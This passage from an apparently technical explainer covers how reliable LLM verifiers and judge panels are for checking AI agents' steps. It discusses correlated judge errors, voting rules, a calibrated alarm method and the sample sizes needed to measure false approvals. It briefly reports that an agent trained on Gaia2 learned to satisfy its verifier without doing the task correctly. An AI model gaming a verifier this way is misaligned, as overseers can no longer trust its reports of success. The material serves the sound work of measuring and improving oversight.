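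Real tasks do differ this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B's attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems succeed 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Under the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Limiting the number of attempts therefore protects the user as well as saving money.

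*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier's gain as its precision minus the success rate of the model it checks. In the table's example, the gain is 16 points with the most lenient verifier and 38 points when the false-approval rate is 20%. The researchers tested 144 pairs of models on reasoning and knowledge questions, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gain matched the measured gain more closely with ten attempts than with three. In their wider comparison, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. The tests used questions with known answers, not agent runs, but the result is a reason to avoid having a model approve its own work.

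The formula leaves out feedback. An agent that learns why the verifier rejected its work may do better on the next attempt, as PolicyGuard's agents often did. It may also find a way to satisfy the verifier without doing the task correctly, as the agent that Meta trained on Gaia2 did.

### Several judges together

Combining the votes of several judges does not always correct for judges that approve too much. Jain and colleagues had 14 judges assess feedback on student programs. Most of the judges caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote did no better, catching 19.2%.

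They then tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. The veto also handled missing votes better. Formatting errors made about 10% of the verdicts unusable. Under the majority rule, each missing vote made approval less likely, while the veto counted only explicit rejections.

The veto still let through 69% of the invalid feedback. The human annotators had labelled about 5,500 pieces of feedback valid and 450 invalid, so the veto would have rejected about 140 invalid pieces and 250 valid ones. Using 14 judgements per item, it would have reduced the share of invalid feedback only from 7.6% to about 5.6%. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

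More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was approved by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have rejected it. If the judges had made their errors independently and each had caught 20% of the invalid feedback, only about 4% would have been approved by all of them.

#### Correcting the total instead of the verdicts

Jain and colleagues also developed a regression that corrects for the judges' leniency. It uses the share of each writer model's feedback that each judge approved. Like the apparent success rate in the first section, this share depends on how much of the feedback is valid and on the judge's TPR and TNR. With 14 writers and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (14 proportions of valid feedback and 28 judge rates). The regression finds the values that best fit the observed shares, while human labels for a few of the writers keep the estimates realistic.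 Without labels, the largest error in the estimated proportions of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled writer, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with five, the error on the remaining labelled writer fell to 1.2 points.

The average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the writers were about equally good. Predicting that each writer would match the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. Only six writers had human labels, so the 1.2 figure also comes from just six tests, each using five writers for fitting and the sixth for testing.

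The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model it judges. That may be reasonable for this feedback, but Andrade and colleagues found that a web verifier's TNR ranged from 47% to 63% depending on the agent. The regression estimates only how much of the feedback is invalid, not which pieces, so it can help a developer compare two agents but can't stop a particular wrong step.

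#### Why nine judges can be worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes, a claim that now appears in surveys such as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). The nine models, from seven families, judged 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

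For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors correlate. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of votes is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

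The effective number describes how much an average of the votes varies by chance, so it doesn't mean that any two judges would do as well as all nine. Some of the shared "errors" may also have been defensible readings of items that people disagreed on, though the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli found similar values on two other language datasets and when judges chose the better of two answers, but didn't test agent runs.

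Newer judges don't seem to be more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of six frontier and five weaker open-weight judges was worth 3.8, but a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate if some of its members are weaker. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, although the mixed panel was more accurate on a second dataset.

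Extra votes can do harm when most judges share a mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems won approval from at least six of eight judges. Voting lowers precision when it increases false approvals by a larger factor than correct approvals. For example, if voting raises the share of correct work approved from 90% to 95% and the share of flawed work approved from 30% to 35%, more of the approved work will be wrong. Voting had this effect on the mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

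In these studies, every judge received the same material. A program that reads a database and a model that looks at screenshots would probably make more varied mistakes, so combining them may help more than adding another model with the same prompt.

### A guarantee about false alarms

A developer who uses a verifier to score every step has many chances to stop a good run by mistake. *E-valuator*, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, limits that risk and works with any verifier that gives a score after each step, such as an estimated probability that the run will succeed.

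1. The developer collects runs with known outcomes and the verifier's scores for each step, and splits them into two parts.
2. On the first part, a simple classifier for each step learns to predict success from all the scores up to that point. The method converts its prediction into a ratio, $M_t$, which estimates how many times likelier those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
3. On the second part, the method looks only at successful runs and records the highest $M_t$ that each one reached.
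4. It sets a threshold that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share $\alpha$ of successful runs will ever exceed.
5. During a new run, the system raises an alarm as soon as $M_t$ passes the threshold.

Using the highest value from each run makes the limit hold for the whole run, however many steps the agent takes. A threshold that allowed 2% false alarms at every step could interrupt a third of successful 20-step runs, as calculated earlier.

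The second part must contain at least 59 successful runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of new successful runs will trigger an alarm, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. The guarantee applies only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs.

A limit on false alarms does not limit false approvals. As Sadhuka and colleagues point out, a rule that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but it approves every failure. If a verifier's scores carried no information, a 10% limit on false alarms would let it catch at most about 10% of failures.

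The results depend heavily on the scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the limit on false alarms was 40% of successful runs. *E-valuator* flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones, so 22% of the failures still passed. Applying the same kind of threshold to the raw scores flagged 12% of the successful runs and 36% of the failures. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 1.3 for *E-valuator* and 0.8 for the raw scores, so combining the scores from several steps improved discrimination rather than just moving the threshold.

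A developer who worries more about false approvals can reverse the method and limit the share of failed runs that raise no alarm. Calibration then requires failed runs, and the method no longer limits false alarms. If the agent fails 10% of the time, collecting 59 failures to set the threshold takes about 590 runs. Neither version can keep both errors low if the scores don't separate good runs from bad.

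### What to measure before relying on a step verifier

A developer needs to know how often the agent's steps are wrong, as well as the verifier's false-approval and false-rejection rates. The developer should measure all three on the agent's own work, because mistakes planted in correct runs may be easier to spot than those the agent makes. Accuracy on correct steps doesn't measure false approvals. People also have to label some of the steps the verifier approved, since false approvals don't appear among its rejections.

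Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that a verifier approves 5 of 50 wrong steps, an observed rate of $\hat p$ = 10%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{u^2}{2n}\pm u\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{u^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{u^2}{n}}, \qquad u=1.96,$$

where $n$ is now the number of wrong steps in the sample. Here it runs from 4% to 21%. If 5% of the agent's steps are wrong, the chance that a 20-step run contains an approved mistake is then anywhere from 4% to 19%. With 20 false approvals among 200 wrong steps, the interval narrows to between 7% and 15%.

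Confirming a very low false-approval rate takes much more evidence. A 100-step run might require a rate below 1%, and showing that with 95% confidence would mean testing the verifier on 299 wrong steps and having it reject every one. If one step in 20 is wrong, a random sample would need about 6,000 labelled steps to include that many wrong ones.

Even these numbers are valid only if the steps are independent. Several wrong steps in one run may have the same cause, and the verifier may miss them all for the same reason. The formula for effective votes gives a rough correction. If 200 wrong steps come from 40 runs, with five in each, and the verifier's errors within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 steps provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent steps. Labelling a few steps from many runs is therefore more informative than labelling every step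 of a few runs.

A verifier's measured error rates also go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier's true negative rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it judged became stronger. They recommend that developers who train a model against a verifier measure both error rates, with intervals, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Replacing a verifier with a larger or newer model does not reliably make it more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges with the next larger or newer model in the same series. Accuracy clearly improved in only 2 of 18 comparisons, both between the two smallest models of one series. A developer can test a new verifier, or a new version of the criteria, on runs that people have already labelled. A new agent makes new mistakes, so testing the verifier on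 its work requires newly labelled runs.
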